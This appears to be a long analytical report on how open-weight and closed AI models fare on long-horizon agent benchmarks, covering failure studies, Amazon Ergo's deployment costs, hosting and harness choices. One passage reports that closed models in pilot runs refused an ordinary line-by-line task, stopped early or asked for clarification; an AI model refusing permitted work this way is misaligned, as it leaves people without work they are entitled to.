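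### ProgramBench and unfinished programs

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a working program and its documentation, but not its source code. The agent must write a new program that behaves the same way. The hidden tests come from fuzzing, which means running the original program on many generated inputs, including unusual ones, and recording what it does. The agent can design the new program however it likes. Models tend to put everything in one large file, which human programmers usually avoid because it makes later changes harder.

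Kimi also fell behind Opus on this test between Moonshot's two tables. In July, Kimi K3 scored 77.8 and Opus 4.8 scored 71.9. In November, K3.1 Pro scored 31.5 and Opus 5.5 scored 65.0. A newer Kimi model is very unlikely to be so much worse at programming, so the test or the measure has probably changed. The July figures may be the average share of hidden tests passed, and the November figures may count only complete or nearly complete programs, but this is unconfirmed.

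Ranking models by tasks passed instead of partial score can reverse their order. On Agents' Last Exam, for example, GLM-5.3 had a higher partial score than GPT-5.6 Sol but passed fewer tasks. Kimi may similarly get most of each program right but leave a few faults that Opus would find.

However, Kimi does well on SWE-Marathon, which also requires complete success. One difference is that most SWE-Marathon projects come with practice tests. In ProgramBench, the agent has to think of inputs to try on the original program and compare the results itself. If Kimi is good at fixing faults revealed by a test but worse at looking for them on its own, it would do well on SWE-Marathon and badly on ProgramBench.

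Some indirect evidence supports this. Desai and colleagues found some weakness in how the agent had checked its work in all but two of 526 failed runs on SWE-Marathon. That makes poor checking a plausible cause of failure, but it doesn't show that Kimi is worse at checking than Opus. Running both models on SWE-Marathon without the practice tests would test this more directly.

Familiarity with SWE-Marathon could also have helped K3.1 Pro. Desai and colleagues published the tasks, scoring code and records of agents' attempts in June, so developers can see the tests even though agents can't during a run. Moonshot could have trained the model on these or similar projects. However, the code for ProgramBench has been public since May, so developers could have trained models for that test too.

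### Terminal-Bench-Science and expert knowledge

Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks they carry out through a computer's command line, and Terminal-Bench-Science does the same with scientific tasks. K3.1 Pro matches Opus 5.5 and beats GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench, so poor command-line skills probably don't explain why it falls so far behind on Terminal-Bench-Science.

A lack of scientific knowledge fits the results better. On HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions that doesn't involve long agent work, K3.1 Pro scores 39.4, Opus 5.5 60.9, Astra 65.8 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 21.6. Each score is within six points of the model's result on Terminal-Bench-Science. Claude Fable 5.1 is an exception, scoring 55.1 on HLE-Diamond but 40.0 on Terminal-Bench-Science. Moonshot's table marks the closed models' results as including fallbacks, so some of Fable's answers may have come from a different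 model.

Letting the agent search for information might close some of this gap. On HLE-Full, a broader set of academic questions, K3.1 Pro trails Opus by nearly nine points without tools but leads by about two with them. But HLE-Full tests single questions, and a scientific project may need knowledge that the agent doesn't recognise as missing.

### Independent and private tests

DeepSWE offers a partial check on Moonshot's figures. It uses tasks written from scratch instead of taken from past repairs, so a model is less likely to have seen the solutions in training. According to Epoch AI, the public leaderboard runs every model in the same harness, mini-SWE-agent, and repeats the whole set four times. Kimi K3 scored 67.3 on that leaderboard, almost the same as the 67.5 that Moonshot got with its own harness. Moonshot's result for K3 therefore doesn't seem to depend on a favourable set-up,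 at least on this test.

Private tasks would give stronger evidence, because developers can't train on them. CAISI's private PortBench is one of the few such tests with published open-weight results. SWE-bench Pro includes problems from 18 private start-up codebases and a held-out set from 12 other codebases. Its creator, Scale AI, has a commercial interest in the field because it sells training data to AI developers. Running Kimi K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 on the start-ups' code would show whether Kimi does as well on software that neither model has seen.

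Two other long tests could help settle whether Kimi has caught up. MirrorCode, from Epoch AI, has 24 tasks and, like ProgramBench, checks whether a rebuilt program gives the same output as the original. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 projects in areas such as scientific computing and AI research, with five attempts per project of up to 20 hours each. It scores each attempt from 0 to 100%, so the average alone wouldn't show how many projects a model had finished. K3.1 Pro's performance on either test is unconfirmed.

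## Experiments on why agents fail over long runs

Kimi K3.1 Pro's uneven coding scores could come from poor checking, gaps in knowledge or familiarity with particular tests. Benchmark scores alone can't separate these causes, because any two benchmarks differ in many ways. Five studies from 2026 help separate them by varying task length, instructions or the software around the agent, and by examining where runs fail. They find that open-weight models often lose their place in long documents and handle unfamiliar desktops much worse than closed models do. Open-weight and closed models share other failures, such as giving up early. None of the studies tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 or Ergo.

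### Losing the place in a long document

An agent that reconciles a ledger has to repeat one small operation thousands of times without skipping a line. *Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026) tested this ability separately from planning and tool use. The model receives a long document and must write out a changed version of every line. The four tasks are working out sums, sorting short lists of identifiers, replacing codes with words from a dictionary, and rearranging a table or filling in its cells.

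The three Nvidia researchers varied the length from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, counting both what the model reads and what it has to write. They gave each model 240 documents at each length. Seven open-weight models completed every length, while an eighth, Olmo 3.1, could handle at most 32,000 tokens. On average, the share of correct lines fell by 62.8% between the shortest and the longest documents.

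| Model | Correct lines, 4,000 tokens | Correct lines, 128,000 tokens | Longest documents with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.9% | 55.4% | 41 of 240 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 88.3% | 44.1% | 11 of 240 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.1% | 13.8% | 0 of 240 |
| Falcon-H1 34B | 71.9% | 3.6% | 0 of 240 |

All seven models accept documents of this length, but that doesn't guarantee they can work through one line by line. Accuracy also depended heavily on the kind of operation. In the longest documents, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 96.1% of the sums right but only 26.2% of the table entries.

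Row numbers greatly improved accuracy. In the standard version, every line has a number, which the model repeats before its answer. Once the model has written "813", it can look for the line with the same number. Without numbers, it has to work out its position from what it has just written. Removing them from the longest documents lowered accuracy by 16.2% for sums, 64.3% for sorting and 66.4% for looking up codes. Sums may have suffered least because the answer repeats the original sum ("5+6=11"), which shows the model which line it has just copied. A sorted list or a translated code is harder to match to its source.

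The scoring accounts for part of this effect. A skipped line loses only one mark when lines are numbered, but without numbers the scoring program compares lines by position, so one skipped line can cause all the later ones to be marked wrong. Even so, the models seem to have lost track of which line they were on rather than what the task was. When sorting, they often wrote correctly sorted lists that didn't match the lists in the document.

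Willette and colleagues also told the models not to think, switched reasoning off or to its lowest setting, and gave them no tools. An agent would normally have both reasoning and tools. Reasoning might have helped a model keep count, and an agent with tools could sort thousands of lists with a few lines of code. The results therefore matter most for work that code can't easily do, such as reading thousands of customer complaints.

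The experiments also can't show whether closed models have the same problem. In pilot runs, closed models often refused the task, stopped early or asked for clarification, so the researchers left them out.

### Human time and agent steps

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) varied the length of whole tasks. Its 396 tasks cover software, web research and document processing, and are grouped into four lengths, from under five minutes to over two hours, by how long they would take a person by estimate. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, for 23,392 runs in total. In the simpler harness, the average pass rate fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest.

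A second score gives partial credit. Each task has three to six parts with different weights, and the score is the total weight of the parts the agent completed.

| Partial credit, average of ten models | Under 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 2 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

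Software scores halved, while document scores barely changed. In an earlier trial, document work scored 0.81 both on the shortest tasks and on those of 30 minutes to two hours, but just 0.58 on the longest. That trial had only 19 tasks, so the full study is better evidence.

The difference is probably due to the number of steps. A document job that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may take an agent only four to eight tool calls, because it can read a whole file at once. A software job of the same length takes 15 to 25 calls, which gives errors more chances to compound.

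The steep drop in the software average came mostly from weaker models, and the strongest models did well even on long tasks. On tasks of more than 30 minutes, Kimi K2.5 passed 82.3% of the software tasks and 83.8% of the document tasks. Llama 3.3 70B, an older and smaller model, passed 12.1% and 53.5%, respectively.

These tasks seem easier than METR's. Kimi K2.5 passed about 80% of the tasks of over two hours, whereas METR's curve for the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking gives a 35% success rate on two-hour tasks. Khanal and colleagues estimated the human times and checked only a sample against their own completion times. Their harness also stopped a run after 120,000 input tokens, so the study can't show how an agent performs over a full day of work. Attempts at SWE-Marathon averaged 27 million tokens in total.

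### Different rankings on short and long tasks

GLM-4.5 Air had the highest pass rate on the shortest tasks, 94.9%, but this lead meant little because the top four models were within two points of each other. On the longest tasks, it came fourth with 66.7%.

GLM's later drop came almost entirely from web research. It passed 50.0% of web tasks longer than 30 minutes, compared with 80.8% for DeepSeek V3. On other tasks of that length, it was slightly ahead of DeepSeek on software and three points behind on documents.

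Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B show the same pattern. Both passed about 75% of the shortest tasks, but Llama passed 54.5% of the longest and Qwen 34.3%. Web research accounts for about three-quarters of Llama's lead on tasks of more than 30 minutes. A model can therefore rank lower because it is bad at one kind of long task, even if it handles long tasks well in general. Someone choosing a model will learn more from a test of the relevant kind of long task than from an overall score.

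### Consistency between runs

Khanal and colleagues also set out to measure reliability, using a "reliability decay curve" that shows how pass^k changes with task length. They ran every task three times, but their main tables give the pass rate and partial credit instead of pass^3. Under the same assumptions as in the earlier examples, Kimi K2.5's 79.8% pass rate on the longest tasks means its pass^3 could be anywhere from 51% to 80%.

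The "variance amplification factor" divides the variance of results on longer tasks by the variance on shorter ones. The strongest models had factors of around 2.5, which the researchers interpret as a sign of capability. But the variance of a pass-or-fail result is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the pass rate, and it is largest when *p* is 50%. DeepSeek V3 passed 93.3% of the shorter tasks and 83.2% of the longer ones, and those two rates alone give a factor of 2.2, close to the published 2.49. The factor adds little information beyond the pass rates and doesn't show whether a model succeeds on the same task every time.

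The measure of "meltdown" is also doubtful. It measures disorder in an agent's last five tool calls, and it flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs on the longest tasks, the highest rate of any model. At the chosen threshold, it can flag a run only if those five calls use at least four different tools. It could therefore flag an agent that is sensibly searching, reading, writing and testing, but not one that is stuck repeating the same call.

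Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) measured consistency more directly in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*. They gave agents four scientific tasks, three of which require finding and running a specialist model. In one, the agent uses images to estimate the redshift of galaxies, which is related to their distance. They ran each task five times in each of 432 set-ups, which differed in instructions, time limit and size of Qwen3.5 model.

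Among answers clearly better than a trivial guess, about 54% of the variation in scores was between repeated runs of the same set-up. On an RNA-folding task, 72% of set-ups finished within the time limit on some of their five runs but not others.

### Clean execution of the wrong method

Wiedmann and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, a closed model, and compared it with the largest Qwen model, Qwen3.5-397B. Sonnet 5 made less than half as many tool calls as Qwen and about a fifth as many tool errors. Its error rate per call was more than two-fifths of Qwen's, so it made fewer errors partly because it made fewer calls. Sonnet 5 also predicted its own scores better, but its average score was lower.

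A tool error here means that a command crashed or that the harness couldn't carry out a request. A script can do the wrong thing without causing a tool error. On the galaxy task, the Qwen agents ran the right specialist model in 99% of runs, but 54% of their submitted answers were little or no better than a trivial guess. Knowing the model's name or how to load it helped only a little. When the agents received a full recipe for the task, every submitted answer matched the specialist model's reference score, so most of the failures came from using the right model incorrectly.

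The agents also chose the wrong model for a set of astronomy questions. Qwen could answer 96.7% of them correctly by itself, but the agents used a weaker specialist model in 99.8% of runs and averaged 68.5%. Neither problem would have appeared in an error log.

The researchers didn't test what lowered Sonnet 5's score. The time limit of five, ten or twenty minutes may have contributed, since it affected Sonnet 5 more than any other setting did, whereas the Qwen models depended most on the information they received. The average also leaves out runs that didn't finish in time. If Sonnet 5 finished more often in the hardest set-ups, those results could have pulled its average down. The comparison shows that making few tool errors doesn't guarantee good work, but it is weak evidence that the Qwen models are better at scientific work.

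### Planning under lasting constraints

Some jobs have rules that apply from start to finish. For example, an agent choosing a set of purchases might have to check every item against the same budget. *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) puts tasks of this kind at the top of a six-level test of tool use, with five tasks per level. It tested GPT-5 and 16 open-weight models, which had at most 32 billion parameters and were all much smaller than Kimi K3. Gemma 4 26B had the best overall result among the open-weight models.

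| Level | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions without tools | 100% | 80.0% |
| One tool call | 100% | 97.8% |
| Two calls in sequence | 73.3% | 82.2% |
| Choosing a step based on an earlier result | 53.3% | 51.1% |
| Combining several sources | 40.0% | 42.2% |
| Planning under lasting constraints | 0% | 10.2% |
| All levels | 60.0% | 59.6% |

Overall, GPT-5 and Gemma performed about equally, and Gemma, run on a Mac, cost about a fifteenth as much per passed task. The results for the three middle levels are too uncertain to show that the models are equally good at those levels. GPT-5's clearest lead was in planning, but it consists of five successes in 49 runs.

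Another open-weight model, Ministral 3 8B, passed 16% of its runs at the planning level. This doesn't show that it plans better than GPT-5, because the margins of error overlap and picking the best of 16 models after the test favours the open-weight side. Five tasks are also too few to establish a general advantage for either side. However, these planning tasks were too hard for all 17 models, even though they take only eight to twelve tool calls.

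The two models failed in different ways. GPT-5 gave up partway in 39% of its planning runs, and in another 24% it made a plan and hardly acted on it. Gemma ran out of steps in 41% and called tools that don't exist in 36%, which GPT-5 never did.

### Unfamiliar software

OSWorld is an established test in which agents operate a Linux desktop by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder version with 305 tasks. An average task has about nine subgoals, and the agent can't start most of them until it has finished the earlier ones. One task is to build a spreadsheet of revenue and expenses, write a report that uses the figures and prepare a presentation with the same chart.

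An agent passes only if it completes every subgoal that is possible on that computer. GPT-5.6 Sol is the judge. Its verdicts on subgoals matched people's 94.1% of the time, while a second person's matched them 95.6% of the time.

| Model | All tasks | Less common programs | Four or more programs | Unfamiliar Linux systems | Clicks that made progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 78.6% | 83.5% | 68.4% | 92.5% |
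| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 81.2% | 70.6% | 74.7% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 76.1% | 70.6% | 78.5% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.0% | 65.8% | 59.6% | 48.1% | 83.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next (open-weight) | 55.1% | 66.7% | 58.7% | 32.9% | 72.4% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 39.3% | 46.2% | 43.1% | 24.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B (open-weight) | 32.1% | 43.6% | 33.9% | 12.7% | 82.7% |
| MiniMax M3 (open-weight) | 28.9% | 40.2% | 30.3% | 10.1% | 39.0% |

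Wang and colleagues report that open-weight models score above 80% on the original OSWorld, while the best reaches 55.1% in their evaluation. Those figures may come from different models. MiniMax M3, the only open-weight model with both scores, fell from 75.2% to 28.9%, while Claude Opus 5 fell only from 83.4% to 75.7%.

Unfamiliar software doesn't explain the whole fall, because the new tasks are also longer and use more programs. Comparing task categories within OSWorld-Pro gives a better idea of its effect. Qwen 3.8 Flash Next passed 66.7% of the tasks with less common programs, about the same as Gemini, but only 32.9% of those on Linux systems and desktops other than the usual Ubuntu with GNOME. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the unfamiliar systems. This comparison is imperfect too, because each category contains different tasks.

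Training data is one possible explanation. Wang and colleagues suggest that models are trained mostly on Ubuntu because developers have little commercial reason to train them on rare Linux desktops. That should affect closed models as well, and some of them did score lower on unfamiliar systems. Claude Sonnet 5 dropped from 82.1% with less common programs to 60.8% on unfamiliar systems.

Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3 also had trouble with basic mouse actions. MiniMax would try to close a window and miss the button. Only about 40% of these two models' clicks brought a subgoal closer, compared with 82.7% for Qwen 3.8 27B, which has about a hundredth of Kimi K3's parameters. Qwen 3.8 27B still finished fewer tasks than Kimi, so accurate clicking isn't enough. The harness may have contributed to the missed clicks, for example if it read a model's screen coordinates on the wrong scale.

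Kimi's weakness with the mouse matters less when an agent can use scripts instead, as most did in Agents' Last Exam. That may be one reason Kimi K3 did much better there relative to closed models.

### Changes to the instructions and the harness

Users can prevent some of these failures without changing the model. In the scientific tasks, better information raised scores more than a larger model did, and it lowered the cost of a run. For long documents, Willette and colleagues recommend numbering the lines, which they tested. They also recommend saving the output in chunks and splitting the work into smaller jobs, but they did not test either.

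Wiedmann and colleagues found that asking an agent to check its work had little effect. Their instructions ranged from no mention of checking to an order not to submit without convincing evidence, but the share of runs in which the agent compared its answer with reference data rose only from 19% to 22%. Giving the agent a tool that scored its current answer instead roughly tripled that share and raised scores on every task for both models tested, Qwen3.5 122B and Step-3.7-Flash.

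The tool had access to the correct answers, so an ordinary user could provide only a weaker version of it. But the result fits the idea that Kimi K3.1 Pro does well on SWE-Marathon partly because the agent can run practice tests there.

The effects of other fixes depended on the model. Karmakar and Chatterjee told four open-weight models to plan first, then act, then submit, and all four did worse. Ministral 3 8B lost 33 points because it often wrote a plan and then answered without carrying it out. A reminder to submit the decision raised the same model's successes on one planning task from zero to five out of five runs. The reminder had no effect on four other models, including GPT-5.

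Giving the agent a notepad didn't help either. One of the two harnesses in Khanal and colleagues' experiment let the agent save notes and showed them to it at every step. On tasks of more than 30 minutes, this helped none of the ten models and lowered Kimi K2.5's partial credit from 0.85 to 0.71. The notes took up part of the 120,000-token allowance, so a harness with a higher limit or shorter notes might do better.

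### Failures shared with closed models

Only the studies of scientific tasks, tool use and desktops include closed models, so it is unknown whether closed models share the other failures.

| Failure | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Losing the place in a long document | all seven tested at full length | untested |
| Inaccurate clicking | Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3, but not Qwen 3.8 27B | rare in Claude and GPT-5.6 models |
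| Doing worse on unfamiliar Linux systems | all six tested, by about half or more | some, by up to about a quarter |
| Inventing tools | Gemma 4 26B | never in GPT-5's planning runs |
| Giving up partway | Gemma 4 26B, 23% of planning runs | GPT-5, 39% of planning runs |
| Persisting with an impossible subgoal | MiniMax M3, 81 steps on average | Claude Sonnet 5, 40 steps on average |
| Using the wrong method | Qwen3.5 models on scientific tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 in Agents' Last Exam |

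The large drop on unfamiliar systems comes closest to being a weakness of open-weight models as a group. Inaccurate clicking and invented tools seem to be faults of particular models, probably because of how their developers trained them. Persistence varies as much within each group as between them. On an impossible subgoal, Kimi K3 spent about 20 steps, Sonnet 5 spent about 40, and Opus 5 spent fewer than 10.

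### Findings that may not hold for the largest models

The results from small models are the least likely to carry over. AgentFloor tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters, and the collapse on software tasks in *Beyond pass@1* had largely disappeared among its three strongest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably do much better than Gemma 4 26B on a ten-step plan. It may also keep track of its place in a long document better than the models Willette and colleagues tested, especially with reasoning switched on, but nobody has published that test.

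A larger model may still use the wrong method. Claude Opus 4.7 often used the wrong one in Agents' Last Exam, and Qwen3.5-397B still needed good instructions on the scientific tasks. The variation between runs could shrink as models improve, since the set-ups with higher scores also had more consistent results.

OSWorld-Pro is the only one of the five studies that includes a model of Kimi K3.1 Pro's size. That model, Kimi K3, still clicked badly, so size alone doesn't solve the problem. Further training might, since Qwen 3.5 122B passed 16.7% of the tasks and the newer Qwen 3.8 Flash Next, which is almost the same size, passed 55.1%. K3.1 Pro is K3 with more training, so K3's result may not apply to it.

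## Running and adapting a downloaded model, with Amazon Ergo as the example

Several failures in those experiments depended on the harness or the instructions as much as on the model. A company that downloads an open-weight model chooses both, along with the hardware, number format and software used to run it. Amazon reports that Ergo beats every other open-weight model it tested on work from Amazon's own businesses, and that a software task costs $1.41 on average. A company running Ergo with its own setup may get different results at a different cost.

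### Experts, number formats and hardware

Ergo's mixture-of-experts design saves computation but not memory. The model uses only about 5% of its parameters (55 billion of 1.1 trillion) for each token, but a component called a router in each layer chooses experts separately for every token, so all the parameters have to stay in memory.

How much memory that means depends on the number format.

| Version | Bits per weight | Size of the weights | Minimum hardware |
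|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | about 2,200 GB | 16 GPUs |
| MXFP8 | about 8 | about 1,100 GB | 8 Blackwell GPUs |
| MXFP4 (default) | about 4 | 626 GB | 4 GB300 GPUs |

Mint takes the hardware figures from the documentation for SGLang, a free program for running models. Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model* notes that Amazon hasn't said what hardware Ergo needs. The sizes of the two larger versions follow from the parameter count.

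MXFP4 saves space by rounding. Four bits can represent only 15 different values: zero, and 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 with either sign. Each group of 32 weights shares a scale that stretches or shrinks those values. If the scale is 1/64, a weight of 0.04 corresponds to 2.56, which rounds to 3 and comes back as 0.047, an error of 17%. Many such errors cancel out when the model adds up thousands of products, but some remain. (The download page that Amazon set up on Hugging Face lists 598 billion parameters, probably because it counts each packed pair of four-bit numbers once.)

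Running Ergo on rented hardware pays off only if the company keeps the hardware busy. If a GPU costs $5 an hour, four cost $480 a day, as much as 340 tasks at $1.41 each. To break even at the speed Amazon reports, the company would need to have three or four tasks running at all times. Ergo may also be slower on other hardware. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's report that Amazon optimised the model for its own chips, and that it was unclear how easy Ergo would be to run elsewhere.

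Privacy alone may not justify the hardware needed to run a downloaded copy of Ergo. According to Business Standard, Amazon doesn't store prompts or outputs when customers use Ergo through Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models.

### Amazon's results and the independent ones

FMR-Bench is the internal benchmark of Amazon's Frontier Model Research group. It contains the Ultra Long Horizon tasks and two other sets: AI SWE, which covers software engineering, and Code Quality, which grades code against a rubric. Amazon kept the tasks out of Ergo's training data and considers them the most objective measure of how Ergo will do on customers' problems. In the table, an asterisk marks a result that Amazon took from an independent leaderboard, and Amazon ran the other tests itself.

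| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (FMR-Bench) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (FMR-Bench) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 |
| Code Quality (FMR-Bench) | 32.1 | 28.1 | 49.6 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 31.5 | 29.3 | 62.3* |
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2* |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 70.0* | 73.3* | 69.5* |
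| AA-Briefcase v1.1 (Elo) | 1,615* | 1,672* | 1,797* |

Ergo beats Kimi K3.1 Pro on all three of Amazon's private sets but on only one of the public tests in the table, FrontierSWE v2. Moonshot may have trained Kimi on tasks that resemble the public tests, which would make the private ones fairer. But Amazon wrote the private tasks and knows what work in its own businesses looks like. If it trained Ergo on similar work, Ergo would have an advantage on those tasks even without having seen them. Another company's work may not resemble either the public or the private tasks.

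The independent results support a more modest claim. On Artificial Analysis' AutomationBench-AA, Ergo is half a point ahead of Opus 5.5 and about three points behind Kimi. On AA-Briefcase, where agents search through thousands of project files, Ergo's score implies it would win 42% of comparisons with Kimi and 26% of those with Opus. EconoTimes' *Amazon's Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reports that Ergo ranked fourth among open-weight models on Agent Arena and 32nd overall. Ergo was only four points ahead of Inkling 2 Small, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab.

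FrontierSWE v2 has the longest projects of the public tests in the table, and both open-weight models score about half as much as Opus on it. GLM-5.3 also scores about half as much, with 30.2 on the independent leaderboard. On these projects, Kimi falls far short of the parity with Opus that Moonshot reported on SWE-Marathon.

Amazon also reports that Ergo took 14.3 minutes per AI SWE task, compared with 21.7 for Kimi. Amazon describes this as 50% faster, while Business Today calculates 34%. Both figures are correct, because Ergo finishes about one and a half times as many tasks per hour and takes 34% less time on each.

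### Cost per successful task

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* calculates a model's cost per task by multiplying the tokens it used by their prices. This covers failed attempts as well as successful ones, so dividing it by the pass rate gives the cost per success. For Ergo on AI SWE, that is $1.41 / 0.654, or $2.16. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $1.58 per attempt and $2.70 per success. Expansión's *Amazon desafía a las IA chinas con un modelo abierto* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 cost about ten times as much per task as Ergo, so a success with Opus 5.5 costs about $17.

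On these figures Ergo looks like a bargain, but they leave out the person who has to find out which attempts succeeded. If an attempt costs *a*, checking it costs *v* and the pass rate is *p*, the cost per success is

(*a* + *v*) / *p*

The table assumes an engineer who costs $100 an hour and catches every failure.

| Cost per success on AI SWE | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
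| Model only | $2.16 | $2.70 | about $17 |
| With 15 minutes of checking per attempt | $40 | $45 | about $46 |
| With 30 minutes of checking per attempt | $79 | $88 | about $75 |

If an engineer spends 15 minutes checking each attempt, a success with Ergo costs only about 12% less than one with Opus. Once checking takes more than about 24 minutes, Opus becomes cheaper, because the engineer spends less time checking failed attempts.

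The formula also leaves out the failed jobs, which someone still has to do. Suppose each one takes the engineer two hours. With 15 minutes of checking, a finished job then costs $1.41 + $25 + 0.346 × $200, or about $96, if Ergo makes the first attempt, and about $69 if Opus does. Opus is cheaper whenever the engineer would need more than about 38 minutes to do a failed job.

Ergo's low price helps most when checking its work costs almost nothing, for instance when a company already has good automatic tests, and least on the longest jobs. Ergo's pass rate on Ultra Long Horizon is 20.5%, so half an hour of checking per attempt costs $244 per success, compared with $83 for Opus, excluding the cost of using either model.

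### Differences between hosts

A company without suitable GPUs can pay a host to run Ergo. ModelIndex.ai's *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine providers on 3 December, including these four.

| Host | Input / output price per million tokens | Cached input | Longest context | Format | Uptime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferenceNet | $0.90 / $2.70 | $0.027 | 1.05 million | MXFP4 | 96.7–98.5% |
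| Amazon Bedrock | $1.00 / $3.00 | $0.03 | 1.05 million | — | 97.8% |
| Featherless | $1.00 / $3.00 | $0.03 | 262,000 | MXFP4 | 94.9% |
| Io Net | $1.00 / $3.00 | $0.08 | 1.05 million | FP4 | 99.5% |

The price of cached input matters more for long tasks than for short ones, because the harness resends the earlier record to the model at every step. Resending 25 million tokens over a run costs $0.75 at $0.03 per million and $2.00 at $0.08, although the main prices are the same.

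The shorter context can change the result as well as the price. If each step adds 3,000 tokens to the record, an agent on Featherless fills its context after about 87 steps, and the harness then has to drop or summarise the earliest steps. With the full context, the agent could run for about 350 steps.

Request failures compound over a long task. If 5% of requests failed at random, an agent that made 100 requests without retrying would finish less than 1% of the time. With up to two retries per request, it would finish about 99% of the time. Real failures come in clusters, so a harness should also be able to save its work and resume later. The uptime figures cover two days at most and may improve.

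ModelIndex.ai's page covers prices and settings, not accuracy, and it is unconfirmed whether Ergo works equally well on every host. Changing a model's number format can affect its performance. A model card on FriendliAI's site compares another model, Inkling-Small, in BF16 and MXFP4 on the same type of GPU. The share of exactly correct tool calls (76.5% and 76.8%) and the score on a set of hard science questions hardly changed, but another tool-calling score fell from 76.6% to 71.0%. That score appears to average over kinds of tool call, so a large loss on an uncommon kind could lower it without much affecting the overall share of correct calls.

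Rounding can also make a model less consistent. According to another card on FriendliAI's site, a compressed version of a model called Ornith scored from 67.5 to 75.5 in six runs of the same 200 tool-calling tasks. The standard deviation was 3.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the BF16 version and 1.2 to 1.7 for the official compressed versions. Six runs are too few to measure the spread precisely, but 3.1 points is about what you'd expect if the model had the same 71% chance of success on every task in every run, which is the worst case for succeeding at the same task repeatedly. Someone who tested this version only once could easily have concluded that compression had improved the model.

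Some versions come without any such test. Hugging Face's *Ornith 1.5 397B MXFP4* is a copy of the model reduced from about 790 gigabytes to 239, and its publisher had not yet compared its output quality with the original's.

### Templates, parsers and other software faults

The software between the weights and the harness does two things that can fail unnoticed. It first converts the conversation into a single text, using a template of markers that show where each instruction, reply and tool result begins. If the template differs from the one the developer used in training, the model still answers, but its input is in an unfamiliar format. The software must then detect when the model's output is a request to use a tool. If the parser misses a request, it passes it on as ordinary text, and the harness may treat the agent as finished.

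In the Hugging Face thread *Tool Call Errors*, a user who had connected a self-hosted model to Claude Code reported that the model couldn't launch any tool calls. The error message pointed to a fault in the code around the model. According to the instructions on FriendliAI's site for another compressed model, that model produces nonsense in SGLang unless the user installs a patch, because SGLang loads one of the scales into only part of where it belongs.

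Anyone would notice faults like these within minutes. A parser that drops one tool call in 200 is more dangerous, because a short trial would probably miss it. An agent that makes 100 calls would lose at least one in 39% of its runs.

### Reproducing published scores

A user can look for hidden faults by running a published test and comparing the score, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. The test version, harness, time limit, context length and reasoning setting all have to match. If Ergo's true pass rate on DeepSWE is 74.2%, a single run of 100 tasks would usually score between 66% and 83%, which is too wide a range to detect a five-point loss. Narrowing the range to 2.5 points either way would take about 1,200 attempts. Running the same tasks on two hosts and comparing the results task by task takes fewer attempts, and counting malformed tool calls takes even less work.

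Amazon's and Moonshot's tables allow a comparison of this kind for Kimi K3.1 Pro, since both companies ran it.

| Test | Moonshot's result for Kimi K3.1 Pro | Amazon's result for Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 75.5 | 77.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 65.7 | 63.3 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 38.1 | 35.7 |
| ProgramBench | 31.5 | 24.1 |

Amazon, a competitor with no reason to inflate Kimi's scores, got results within 2.4 points of Moonshot's on three of the tests. This is good evidence that those scores don't depend on Moonshot's own installation. The gap on ProgramBench is larger. Amazon counted programs that were "almost resolved", so the two figures aren't comparable if Moonshot used a different threshold.

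### Choosing a harness

A correctly installed model can still do badly in an unsuitable harness. *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with long jobs, such as building a board game in five stages that each depend on the one before. The full benchmark has 32 of these scenarios and 138 tasks, and a scenario takes about 90 tool calls on average. To compare harnesses, the researchers ran six models on ten scenarios, using their own harness and the agent-building kits from Anthropic and OpenAI. The scores are the average share of criteria met.

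| Model | AgencyBench's harness | Anthropic's kit | OpenAI's kit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | **71.3** | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | **58.7** |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | **46.9** |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (open-weight) | **50.5** | 44.6 | 37.7 |
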